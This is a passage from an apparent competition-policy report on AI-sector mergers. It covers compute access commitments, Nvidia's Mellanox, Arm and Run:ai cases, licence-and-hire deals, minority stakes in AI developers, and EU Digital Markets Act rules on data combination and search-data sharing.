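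Google's promise to treat watchmakers like other app developers fills this gap for Android. The same benchmark works for a messaging service's ordinary business interface, which many companies use. It fails for functions that only an assistant would want, because airlines and shops don't have them, which leaves no other company's access to compare with that of rival assistants. The Kustomer benchmark fits those functions better, because the buyer would have to give rivals a function once a sizeable proportion of its own assistant's users used it, subject to the privacy limits on reading other people's messages.

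The buyer would still have a head start, since it would not have to give rivals access until the function was popular. Google has up to a year to give health apps a new type of Fitbit data. A similar delay here could decide who wins the market, because Meta launched Muse and shut out competing agents in the same month. The clause should require the buyer to open a function to rivals on the day it offers it to its own users.

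## Would access commitments work when the prize is computing power?

Google can share a heart-rate reading with any number of health apps, but a chip running one company's job cannot run another's at the same time. This makes a promise to supply computing power harder to keep, and harder to check, than Google's promise to supply Fitbit data. Such a promise can probably stop a chip or cloud company from forcing customers to buy its products together or from making them incompatible with rivals' products. It is much weaker at stopping the company from serving itself first when capacity is short.

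### Why compute is not like data

AI developers train and run most of their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A large training run can use thousands of them for weeks. Many developers rent the chips by the hour from cloud companies.

Data separation would not help in a cloud acquisition, because the buyer gets no set of records that it could keep separate from the rest of its business. The danger is foreclosure of rival AI developers, so the relevant Fitbit commitment is Google's promise to keep supplying health apps with data through the Web API.

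Paragraph 7 of that promise doesn't specify a quantity, because serving one more app costs Google almost nothing. Chips, by contrast, have been scarce. In November 2025 Nvidia, which designs most of the GPUs used for AI, reported that "cloud GPUs are sold out". In August 2026 it reported quarterly data centre revenue of $89 billion, more than double the year before, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said demand was accelerating (Nvidia, 2026).

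A promise to sell computing power to rivals is most expensive to keep when chips are scarce, which is also when rivals need the access most. If a cloud company makes €1 of profit on every hour of chip time it rents out, it gains by supplying a rival while it has idle chips. Once all its chips are busy, each hour it sells to the rival is an hour its own AI lab goes without. If that hour is worth €4 to the lab, the company loses €3 by keeping its promise.

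Customers who get compute can also be served badly, because its value depends on its price, how long they wait for it, the network that connects the chips and the software that runs them.

### Nvidia's promises to China

China has the longest experience with a supply promise for AI chips. In March 2019 Nvidia agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment that lets thousands of processors work on one task. Mellanox had Chinese customers, so the deal needed approval from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority.

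Nvidia and Mellanox sold different products that customers used together. Nvidia had 95–100% of the Chinese market for GPU accelerators, and Mellanox had 80–85% of the market for specialised equipment to connect them, according to the law firm AnJie (Conventus Law, 2020). SAMR feared that the merged company would force customers to buy both products, make each work badly with other companies' equipment, or exploit confidential information that rival manufacturers had to share with it.

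SAMR cleared the purchase on 16 April 2020 with seven conditions, two of them confidential. Under the five public ones, Nvidia had to:

- let Chinese customers buy GPUs and networking equipment separately, without worse prices or service for those who bought only one
- supply both on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms
- keep both compatible with other companies' equipment
- keep Mellanox's communication software open source
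- protect rivals' confidential information

SAMR can check compliance through a trustee or its own inspections, according to Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025). After six years Nvidia may ask SAMR to lift the conditions, which stay in force until SAMR agrees. This suits a scarce input better than Google's fixed end date for the Web API, because Nvidia has to show that the market has changed.

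One cloud executive doubted from the start that the conditions addressed the main problem. The executive told Caixin (*Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal*, 2020) that forced bundling was not much of a worry, because both companies' products sold well anyway. The executive was more worried that customers would have even fewer alternatives, and so less bargaining power.

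In August 2022 the US government began to require licences for exports of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China, and Nvidia offered Chinese customers less powerful versions. SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024, and on 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and the Mellanox conditions. The notice, which Geopolitechs translated, did not specify which condition. Nvidia said in its quarterly filing of August 2026 that SAMR regarded the degraded chips as unfair discrimination against Chinese customers.

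If Nvidia's explanation is right, the case is poor evidence that the company tried to shut anyone out, since US law forbade it to sell Chinese customers the better chips. The announcement also came during US-China trade talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). But the case does show that a promise to supply everyone equally can become impossible to keep when governments control who may buy the product. Paragraph 35 of Google's commitments lets the company depart from them to obey the law, while the five public Chinese conditions, as Conventus Law lists them, have no such exception.

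Beijing has also restricted the trade that its own conditions were meant to protect. Washington began licensing some sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, in August 2025, and small numbers of the more powerful H200 in February 2026. According to Nvidia's filing, the Chinese government restricted purchases of both. Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre computing market.

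SAMR had still not published final conclusions in early December 2026, according to *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026). The conditions remained binding, although Nvidia had been able to ask for their removal since April. Geopolitechs puts the ordinary maximum fine at 10% of the previous year's sales.

The confidential conditions also mattered. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two committees of the US House of Representatives under oath that Nvidia had agreed not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States. The committees published the transcript, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). The Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) reports that China wanted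 to make sure its customers would keep access to the technology. In 2020 an American semiconductor expert had told Caixin that Mellanox's products might escape US restrictions because its engineers worked in Israel, and the condition would have helped keep that possible.

An access commitment is weaker when it is secret, because customers cannot complain that a company broke a promise they have never read. Google's promises to health apps and watchmakers, by contrast, are public.

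### Britain and the promises about Arm

In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company that designs processor technology and licenses it to chipmakers, including Nvidia's competitors. The CMA concluded in July 2021 that the merged company would have the ability and a motive to harm Nvidia's rivals by restricting their access to Arm's technology.

Nvidia offered six commitments, including keeping Arm's open licensing programme and technical support. According to The Stack, they would have lasted only five years.

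The CMA did not believe that any behavioural remedy would provide the clear-cut solution required in its first phase. It also doubted that selling part of Arm's licensing business would be enough, because that part might be hard to detach and might lose the benefits of scale.

The CMA's doubts are understandable because a chipmaker needs more from Arm than a licence. Arm could keep licensing to everyone while its best engineers worked on Nvidia's next chip and rivals waited longer for answers. The five-year limit adds another problem. If a rival needs three years to develop a chip and starts in the third year of the promise, the chip reaches customers in the sixth, when Nvidia could already refuse to license the next design. The rival might therefore look for another supplier well before the promise ran out.

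In November 2021 the British government ordered an in-depth investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal the following month, and the companies abandoned it in February 2022, shortly before the CMA's planned hearings. Nobody found out whether Nvidia would have kept its promises. The CMA had rejected Nvidia's proposed conduct remedies, but an in-depth review would have given Nvidia a chance to improve its offer. Google's first offer in the Fitbit case also failed in the first phase.

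### Run:ai and the software that shares out chips

The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions on 20 December 2024, after Italy referred the case to it. Run:ai is a startup that makes orchestration software, which companies use to decide which of their computing jobs run on which GPUs, and when.

The Commission accepted that Nvidia was dominant in GPUs for data centres, but found that it had "neither the technical ability nor the incentive" to make them work badly with competing orchestration software (Data Center Dynamics, *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai*). Run:ai did not have a significant position in orchestration software, and customers had enough alternatives.

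Ten days earlier, a coalition of civil society organisations had argued against the deal in *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024). They wrote that Run:ai's software would become an "additional barrier around its chip empire", because Nvidia used its software to strengthen its position in chips. The Commission assessed one small acquisition, while the coalition was worried about a series of them, each of which might look harmless. The Commission's reasoning about this one acquisition is fairly convincing, since a customer who disliked Run:ai under Nvidia could choose another product and keep the same chips.

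The result might well have been different if Nvidia had bought a large cloud company. Companies that use Run:ai decide the order in which their own jobs run, whereas a cloud company decides the order for all its customers, some of which may compete with its owner.

### Equal prices, unequal treatment

Suppose an AI developer buys a cloud company and promises to charge every customer, including its own lab, the same list price of €3 per chip per hour. If the lab and a rival each rent 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, each pays €30 million. The owner can keep this promise exactly and still favour its lab.

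The cloud has room for only one of the two jobs at a time, and the lab's job is first in the queue. It runs from 1 March to mid-April. The rival's job then runs until late May, so the rival's model comes out six weeks later.

A new generation of chips works twice as fast and costs €4.50 an hour, again the same price for everyone. The lab takes all of them, so the rival has to use the old chips. The lab finishes in 500 hours and pays €22.5 million, while the rival takes 1,000 hours and pays €30 million.

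The lab's chips are all in one building, but the rival's are in several and spend more time waiting for data from one another over the network. If the lab's chips do useful work 80% of the time and the rival's only 60%, the rival needs about 1,333 hours for the same training and pays €40 million.

Any customer that sells its models only through the owner's cloud gets back a third of its spending as credits. The lab already qualifies, so its training run in effect costs €20 million. The rival would have to stop selling through other clouds to get the same discount.

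An authority could prohibit discrimination in general, not only in list prices. But most of the practices this would cover have an ordinary commercial explanation. Cloud companies normally give priority to customers who reserve early and discounts to those who spend more. The owner could tell its lab when the next chips will arrive, and the lab could reserve them before other customers knew they were coming.

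### What a monitor would have to measure

The Monitoring Trustee in the Fitbit case mostly checks whether someone had permission to see the data. With computing power, everyone has permission, so the trustee would have to measure how well the owner serves each customer.

A monitor would need a record of every large request, showing the number and type of chips and the dates the customer requested and received them. It would also need the price after credits and discounts, the share of each chip generation that goes to the owner's lab, and how often the owner interrupts customers' jobs. To test the network, it could run the same small program on the lab's chips and on a rival's and compare the times.

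The list should also cover the owner's total capacity, including chips ordered but not yet received. Without this information, the trustee cannot tell a real shortage from a refusal when the owner tells a rival that it has no capacity left.

The trustee would also need a fair comparison. If the lab waits five days for its chips and other customers wait twenty, that may be because the lab reserved six months ahead. The trustee could compare only customers who asked for similar quantities at similar notice, but the lab may be the only one that ever asks for 10,000 chips. Anonymous test purchases would help with small orders. An order of 100 chips for ten hours costs €3,000 at the list price, but the trustee would learn little from it about how the owner treats a customer who needs a hundred times as many.

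Half-yearly audits would also be too slow. In the queue example, the harm is over in six weeks, and even a preliminary ruling under the Fitbit arbitration procedure takes about two and a half months. The trustee would need continuous access to the cloud's scheduling records, and someone would need the power to order the owner to release chips within days.

Monitoring how a company allocates computing power is possible. Competition authorities in the EU, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea have already asked Nvidia for information on subjects that include how it allocates its supply, according to its filing. But they asked in order to investigate, and checking allocation daily for ten years would be a much bigger job.

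A fixed share would be simpler to check than equal treatment. If rivals used 30% of the cloud's chips before the merger, the owner could promise them at least 30% of each generation afterwards. The share has to be fixed in advance, because a rule that divides chips in proportion to requests is easy to manipulate. Suppose the cloud has 100,000 chips, the owner's lab asks for 90,000 and rivals ask for 60,000. Each side gets two-thirds of its request, so rivals get 40,000. If the lab asks for 140,000 instead, rivals get only 30,000. Charging customers for everything they request would deter rivals from exaggerating, but not the lab, whose payments stay within the same company.

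### Keeping up with new chips

Merger conditions often protect the terms that customers had before the deal. Slaughter and May's *蛇年回顾* (2026), a review of Chinese competition enforcement in 2025, lists continuity of supply and terms no worse than before among the main aims of China's recent merger conditions. This protection would quickly lose its value for AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were selling out in November 2025, and their successor, Vera Rubin, was in full production by August 2026. A rival with guaranteed access only to Blackwell could soon be training on outdated hardware.

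The update mechanism in the Fitbit commitments requires Google to share a new type of data once three of five large competitors do. A similar commitment for cloud computing could require the cloud's owner to offer a new chip generation to outside customers once three of the five largest other clouds do.

The details would need to change, however. Google has up to a year to comply, which could be long enough for a new generation of chips to arrive. The mechanism also sets no quantity, so an owner could offer 100 new chips to the public and keep 50,000 for its lab. And the comparison assumes that the other companies want to sell, but three of the largest clouds belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all develop AI models. If each held back its newest chips for a few months, none would trigger the duty for the others.

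Chips that a cloud company designs for itself, such as Google's TPUs, would escape the mechanism altogether if no other cloud offered them.

A better trigger would be the owner's own use, so that outside customers become entitled to their fixed share of a new generation of chips on the day the owner's lab gets it for training. The Android commitment is a useful precedent. The European Commission made Google give watchmakers the same access as other developers to previews, the early versions that developers use to prepare their apps (paragraph 12). A cloud owner could likewise promise to give rivals the same advance notice of new chips as it gives its lab. The owner would need an exception for testing, as Google has in paragraph 14, but with a limit on the number of chips so that the lab could not train an entire model under the exception.

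### The case for a supply promise

A supply promise is easier to monitor than Google's advertising ban because customers can see much of what happens. An AI company knows when it asked for chips, when it got them and how fast its training ran. The largest customers also have engineers who can measure network performance and lawyers who can file complaints. But customers cannot see how the owner treats its own AI lab, so the trustee's records would be most useful there.

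An authority could strengthen the promise by requiring the owner to sign contracts with named rivals before the deal closes. The contracts would specify how many chips the owner must give each rival, of which generation and on which dates, with a penalty for every day of delay. The rivals could then enforce the contracts in court themselves. Startups founded after the merger would not have these contracts, so part of the reserved capacity would have to remain open to newcomers.

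Allowing the deal may also produce more compute than blocking it. If a rich buyer doubled a cloud's capacity from 100,000 to 200,000 chips and rivals kept access to 30% of it, they would have 60,000 chips instead of 30,000. Reserving that share reduces the buyer's motive to expand, since three in ten new chips would go to its competitors, but the competitors would pay for them.

The promise also need not last forever, because rivals can build data centres or sign up with other clouds, and a few years of guaranteed supply may be enough to get them through a shortage. The record on the compatibility and forced bundling rules is modestly encouraging. In more than six years, no authority appears to have specifically found that Nvidia broke those parts of the Mellanox conditions, though this may be partly because US export controls left Nvidia with few AI chips to sell in China.

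Before accepting a promise to keep supplying outside customers, an authority should ask for the buyer's internal plans for the cloud's capacity. If the purchase price makes sense only because the buyer expects to move chips from those customers to its own lab, the buyer would have a strong motive to evade the promise. If the plans show that the buyer expects to keep earning money from outside customers, the promise would require little beyond what the buyer already intends to do.

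## Which AI deals does merger review not reach?

An authority can demand promises about data or chips only if it has the power to review the deal, and some of the most important AI deals since 2024 fell outside that power. In some cases the startup had too few sales to reach the notification thresholds. In others a large company took the startup's technology and staff, or a big stake in it, without buying the company.

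### Too few sales to count

A startup with EU sales of €5 million falls short of the EU's main threshold for merger review, which is €250 million for each firm. It also misses an alternative threshold of €100 million, which adds conditions about sales in individual member states. Fitbit met the main threshold because of its watch and tracker sales. If Google had bought a free health app with as many users, the Commission might have had no right to review the purchase, although the data could have been just as useful for advertising.

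With a turnover test, firms can tell from their accounts whether they must notify a deal, and authorities do not have to examine thousands of harmless ones. But turnover measures what a company has already earned, while the buyer of an AI startup usually pays for what its technology or data might earn later.

Germany and Austria therefore added thresholds based on the price of the deal, €400 million in Germany and €200 million in Austria. They were meant to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a startup to shut it down. According to the law firm Weil's *Where there's a will, there's a way*, written soon after the EU court's 2024 Illumina judgment, neither threshold had yet caught one.

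### Illumina and the call-in powers

Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets member states refer deals to the Commission that fall below its thresholds. In 2021 the Commission began to encourage referrals even from states that could not review the deal under their own laws. It used this approach to review the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a US developer of cancer blood tests with no European sales, and prohibited the deal in 2022. On 3 September 2024, the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission cannot accept a referral from an authority that has no jurisdiction over the deal (Geisel and Bourgeois, 2025, *How Illumina/Grail Is Affecting EU Merger Control 1 Year On*).

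The judgment left an opening because several countries have call-in powers, which let their authorities demand notification of a deal below the national thresholds if they see a risk to competition. Within weeks of the judgment, Italy used its power on Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, a maker of chip-sharing software whose revenue EU Reporter describes as negligible. The Italian power also covers deals between foreign companies, which then have 30 days to notify or face fines, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia-Run:ai acquisition*. Italy referred the purchase to the Commission, which accepted the case on 31 October 2024 and cleared it without conditions.

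Nvidia sued anyway, on 10 January 2025. It argues that the Commission misread Article 22 and the Illumina judgment by accepting a referral based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers", and that Italy made its request too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-15/25*, 2025). At the hearing in March 2026, Nvidia called the referral an "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers without new legislation (Boyce, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*, 2026). The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts. MLex reported that nine European countries, including Italy, France and Spain, intervened for the Commission, and the US lobby group Chamber of Progress for Nvidia.

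Nvidia's case is weaker than Illumina's in one respect, because Italian law did give the Italian authority power over the deal. Nvidia's complaint about legal certainty is more serious, because a company can calculate its turnover but can't know in advance whether the authority will see a risk. The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet. In the summer of 2026, the law firm Weil wrote in *Catch me if you can part II* that it still expected a judgment within months, and that the Commission had accepted no other call-in referral since Run:ai.

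If Nvidia wins, national authorities will keep their call-in powers but may have to use them separately. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, called this prospect a "huge headache" because several countries would review the same deal at different times (Boyce (2026), *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Separate reviews would also be a problem for commitments like Google's. The Commission can negotiate one trustee and one data silo for the whole EU, but an Italian condition might protect only people in Italy.

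Nine EU countries have call-in powers, and Gray expected another twelve to get them. He said that nearly every country with the power, apart from Italy, had called in only one merger. The cases Weil lists include Uber's purchase of a Danish taxi company and an Irish software deal, but none involves an AI developer.

Authorities can also act after a deal has closed. In its 2023 Towercast judgment, the European Court of Justice confirmed that a national authority may treat a completed purchase as an abuse of dominance. France imposed the first fine on this basis in November 2025, on the medical booking company Doctolib. The fine was only €50,000 because the law had been unclear when Doctolib made the purchase. This approach applies only to a buyer that is already dominant, so it might cover Nvidia but not a company that buys a startup to catch up with the leaders.

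### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays a startup to use its technology and recruits its founders and best engineers. The startup continues to exist, at least formally. Most of the figures below come from a letter from US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) to the US competition agencies. The Poolside figures and the lower figure for Groq come from The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

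| Deal | Reported price | What the buyer got | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, a chatbot developer, March 2024 | $650 million | Access to Inflection's models and most of its staff | Cleared in Britain; FTC inquiry without a public result |
| Google and Windsurf, a coding assistant, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence, two founders and research staff | None made public |
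| Nvidia and Groq, a chip designer, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Non-exclusive licence, the founder, the president and other staff | Justice Department inquiry |
| Nvidia and Poolside, an AI developer, 2026 | $6 billion | Licence to its system for building models, and 109 staff | None made public |

The Inflection deal affected investors much as a sale would have. According to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring, and Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

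Three European authorities considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger despite its form. Britain's CMA decided in September 2024 that the team and its know-how, together with the licence, were enough of a business for the deal to count as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also thought the deal amounted to a merger, since Microsoft had obtained what it needed to take over Inflection's market position. But Inflection's sales were too small for the EU thresholds, and the member states that had asked the Commission to take the case withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment. Germany's competition authority agreed that the deal was a merger, and the price exceeded its €400 million threshold, but it had no jurisdiction because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

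The Next Web suggests that a licence followed by recruitment may escape EU law because neither step alone is a merger. In the Inflection case, however, the definition of a merger was flexible enough to cover the deal, and the obstacle to review was Inflection's small size in Europe. It would be harder to treat the Groq deal as a merger on the same reasoning, because Groq kept part of its team and its business.

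The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the US merger notification law, bases its thresholds mainly on the value of what the buyer acquires, so a startup's low revenue does not by itself exempt a deal. But the Act covers only voting shares, assets and stakes in unincorporated businesses, and a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers may be none of these, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). If Nvidia had bought Groq's shares for $17 billion, it would have had to notify regulators and wait before closing.

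Under a federal rule, the agencies must disregard any device that firms use to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal. To apply the rule, they would have to show that avoidance was the purpose, and a company can usually point to other reasons for preferring a licence, such as speed or leaving the startup's debts behind. The penalty is also small. At a little over $53,000 a day, a full year without the required filing would cost about $19 million, or 0.1% of the price of the Groq deal.

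Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, said in January 2026 that his agency would examine whether AI companies should have notified such deals. Officials also worry that these deals severely weaken young competitors, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). US antitrust law lets the FTC and the Justice Department challenge a harmful acquisition even if the firms did not have to notify it. By mid-2026 neither agency had brought a case, which Goodwin sees as a sign that bringing one may be difficult without evidence of deliberate avoidance.

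The Justice Department has gone furthest with Groq. It opened an inquiry soon after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The Next Web considers fines possible but a forced reversal unlikely. Nvidia can argue that the licence is non-exclusive and that Groq still exists, but Groq has had to raise $650 million to rebuild around the people who stayed. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting, the department is also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. If so, the harm would be close to the forced bundling that China's Mellanox conditions prohibit, but the Groq deal has no such conditions.

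By contrast, merger review does reach Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of all of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The department can ask this before the companies combine, while it still has the leverage to obtain conditions.

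### Buying part of a company

A minority stake can give an investor a startup's cooperation without giving the investor control. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new research laboratory. Press reports described the stake as non-voting, which would explain why Meta did not need clearance in the United States. No authority appears to have published a finding on the deal.

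Scale's customers included Meta's competitors, whose projects could reveal what they were training their models to do. Google, the largest customer, and many others cut ties with Scale. Within weeks, Scale laid off 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors, according to Warren and colleagues. Because these customers left, Meta probably gained little information about them, but AI developers lost an independent supplier. A Fitbit-style separation between Scale's customer data and Meta, with an outside trustee, might have persuaded some customers to stay, but no authority had occasion to demand one.

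In Britain, the CMA can review a stake that gives the investor "material influence" over a company's policy, a lower bar than control. It considered three AI partnerships and found that it could not review any of them:

- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024).** Amazon had invested $4 billion, and Anthropic used its cloud and chips. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold, and the two companies did not meet the alternative test based on market share, so the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence.
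- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024).** Google had invested more than $2 billion and supplied computing power. The CMA found that this had not given it material influence.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025).** Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. The CMA accepted that it had held material influence since 2019, but found that this had not grown into control. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become freer to buy computing power elsewhere.

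The OpenAI decision took more than a year. It shows that a merger test is a poor fit for a relationship that changes with each new contract, because an authority must identify a moment when control passes, and there may never be one. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

Parliament has since widened the CMA's powers. From January 2025, the CMA can also review a deal if one firm has at least 33% of the supply of some product in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other firm has a link to the UK. This test does not depend on the target's sales. Amazon's investment might therefore qualify today, but only if it gave Amazon material influence.

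The most detailed public account of such partnerships is the FTC's January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. It covered the same three partnerships, and the agency could compel the companies to hand over their contracts. The report found that the AI developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and gets $3 billion back as cloud fees, it has financed its own sales, and the developer has less to spend with other suppliers.

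The contracts also gave the cloud companies shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusivity. Until January 2025, for example, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The staff were concerned that the investors could obtain sensitive technical and business information about a developer that others could not get. They also thought the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other companies to get computing power and engineers. Warren and colleagues quote the staff's warning about "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms".

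The staff did not find that any of the partnerships broke the law, so their report is better evidence of what the contracts contain than of harm. Still, a merger authority would want to change the terms they describe, and it cannot ask for changes if it finds no merger.

### When one person owns both companies

On 28 March 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI, his AI company, had bought X, his social network, in an all-share deal. It valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting debt. Musk said the deal would combine the two companies' data, models, computing power, distribution and staff, so it involved every asset that matters in the AI acquisitions discussed so far.

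Merger control generally ignores a deal between companies with the same controlling owner, because nobody gains control. No authority appears to have reviewed the purchase. The exemption makes sense when the worry is lost competition between the two companies, since companies under one owner already had little reason to compete. It fits less well with the Commission's concern about Fitbit, that a powerful company would gain data its rivals could not match.

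But a review of xAI's purchase of X would probably have changed little. xAI had already trained its Grok models on X posts, and Musk could have continued the arrangement by contract. Privacy law was the more practical constraint. After the Irish Data Protection Commission took X to court in 2024, X agreed to stop using certain posts by Europeans to train Grok. The regulator opened a wider inquiry in April 2025.

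### Proposals to widen review

Most European proposals would extend the call-in powers. France, Luxembourg, Slovakia, Sweden and the Netherlands were considering new or broader powers in mid-2026, according to Weil. The Commission's new merger guidelines will not bring more deals under review, because they govern how it assesses mergers, not which ones it may review. The April 2026 draft includes minority shareholdings as a possible source of harm, but the Commission would still need jurisdiction over the deal.

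In the United States, Warren and colleagues want the agencies to treat licence-and-hire deals as mergers, and to block or reverse those that break the law. But on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down an expanded notification form, so the agencies now receive less information even about ordinary acquisitions. They have asked for comments on a replacement. A new rule could treat a licence as the purchase of an asset if the buyer also hires most of the startup's technical staff within a year, for example. Companies might hire just under half to avoid the rule, so it would also need some room for judgement.

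Critics object that wider review would discourage investment in startups, because investors often get their money back by selling to a large company. Suppose a leading AI developer offers €500 million for a startup whose next-best offer is €300 million. If review creates a 5% chance that an authority blocks the better offer, the expected sale price falls by €10 million, or 2%, before legal costs and delay. That loss seems tolerable in exchange for checking the few deals that matter. It would be much larger if authorities blocked such deals often or if the startup had no other buyer.

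Ferguson attributes the spread of licence-and-hire deals partly to the previous administration's hostility to acquisitions. If he is right, stricter review of acquisitions pushes companies towards deals that authorities find harder to detect and that can leave the staff who are not hired worse off than a sale would.

Gray defends call-in powers as "pro-business" because countries have introduced them while raising their ordinary notification thresholds. Ireland received about 100 notifications in 2025, and he expected its new thresholds to remove about half. Startups would gain certainty if authorities reserved call-in powers for a small group of buyers. The Commission's draft guidelines take a similar approach to assessing deals. Their "innovation shield" would generally protect purchases of small, research-driven companies unless the buyer is a gatekeeper or the largest firm in the market.

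Gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act must already tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, even those below the merger notification thresholds. This duty covers only deals that count as mergers, and it doesn't give the Commission power to impose conditions. Lawmakers could extend it to large licence-and-hire deals with little burden on startups. It would still not cover Nvidia, which the Commission has not designated as a gatekeeper.

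## Are standing rules or refusals better than conditions?

Merger conditions bind a company only if it buys something that an authority can review. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets permanent rules for the largest platforms whether or not they buy anything. Standing rules now cover some of what Google's Fitbit commitments left out, but they are slow to take effect and don't apply to most AI developers. An authority that distrusts a company's promises can also refuse the deal. A refusal needs no trustee to monitor compliance, but it gives up any benefits of the deal.

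### A consent rule instead of a data silo

The DMA applies to gatekeepers, companies the European Commission has designated because they run a very large "core platform service", such as a search engine, app store or operating system. A company normally qualifies if it has EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Google's designated services include Search, Maps, YouTube, Android and its advertising services, and Google has had to comply with the rules since 7 March 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

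Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act is a general version of the data separation Google promised in the Fitbit case. Unless the user consents, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services, or use data from one in the other. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper must wait a year before asking again for the same purpose. Google therefore needs an EU Fitbit user's consent before it combines their heart-rate data with their search data, regardless of its merger commitments.

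Article 5(2) has no end date, while Google's promise to let Europeans refuse the use of their data by YouTube or Maps expires in 2030. Article 5(2) also covers the route of a run, which the promise leaves out, and some uses by the health services that the promise exempts. For example, Google may not add a user's search history to the data its health coach uses unless the user agrees. If the coach uses only Fitbit readings, it combines no data, so Article 5(2) does not restrict it.

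The Fitbit commitments bar Google from using a runner's pulse for advertising even if she agrees, whereas Article 5(2) of the DMA allows it with her consent. If seven in ten Fitbit users consented, Google could use their data to target ads, and its rivals would still have none. Article 5(2) therefore could not fully replace the advertising ban.

Enforcement of the DMA has shown that the effect of its consent rule depends heavily on how a company asks for consent. From November 2023 Meta let European users of Facebook and Instagram choose between paying a monthly fee for a version without ads and agreeing to the combination of their data for personalised ads. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had not offered an equivalent service that used less personal data. Meta agreed to offer one from January 2026, almost two years after the rule began to apply to it. Consent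 under the DMA can be meaningful, but users got this option only after the Commission had argued over the wording and price of the alternatives.

Article 14 requires a gatekeeper to report planned acquisitions and describe each deal, its value, its rationale and the firms' turnover. The Commission passes this information to the member states, which can ask the Commission to review a deal if their own law gives them power over it.

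The DMA has one sanction that affects mergers directly. If the Commission finds that a gatekeeper has systematically broken the rules, which requires at least three non-compliance decisions within eight years, it may ban the company from certain acquisitions for a limited time.

### Google's search data

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to share search data with rival search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The data must cover what people typed, which results they saw and what they clicked, but Google has to anonymise it first. Google opened a programme to license the data the day before the duty took effect in March 2024. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It also reports that Google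 published the data quarterly, and that the data was on average four and a half months old when a customer received it.

That filter removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). A small search engine can already answer common queries such as "weather Paris", so it would gain most from data on unusual searches, which the filter left out. Google also excluded AI chatbots that search the web, and hardly anyone used the programme.

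After two years of talks, the Commission opened a formal procedure in January 2026 and ordered new terms on 16 July. The decision specifies, in more than 300 pages, how Google must comply. It neither finds that Google broke the law nor imposes a fine.

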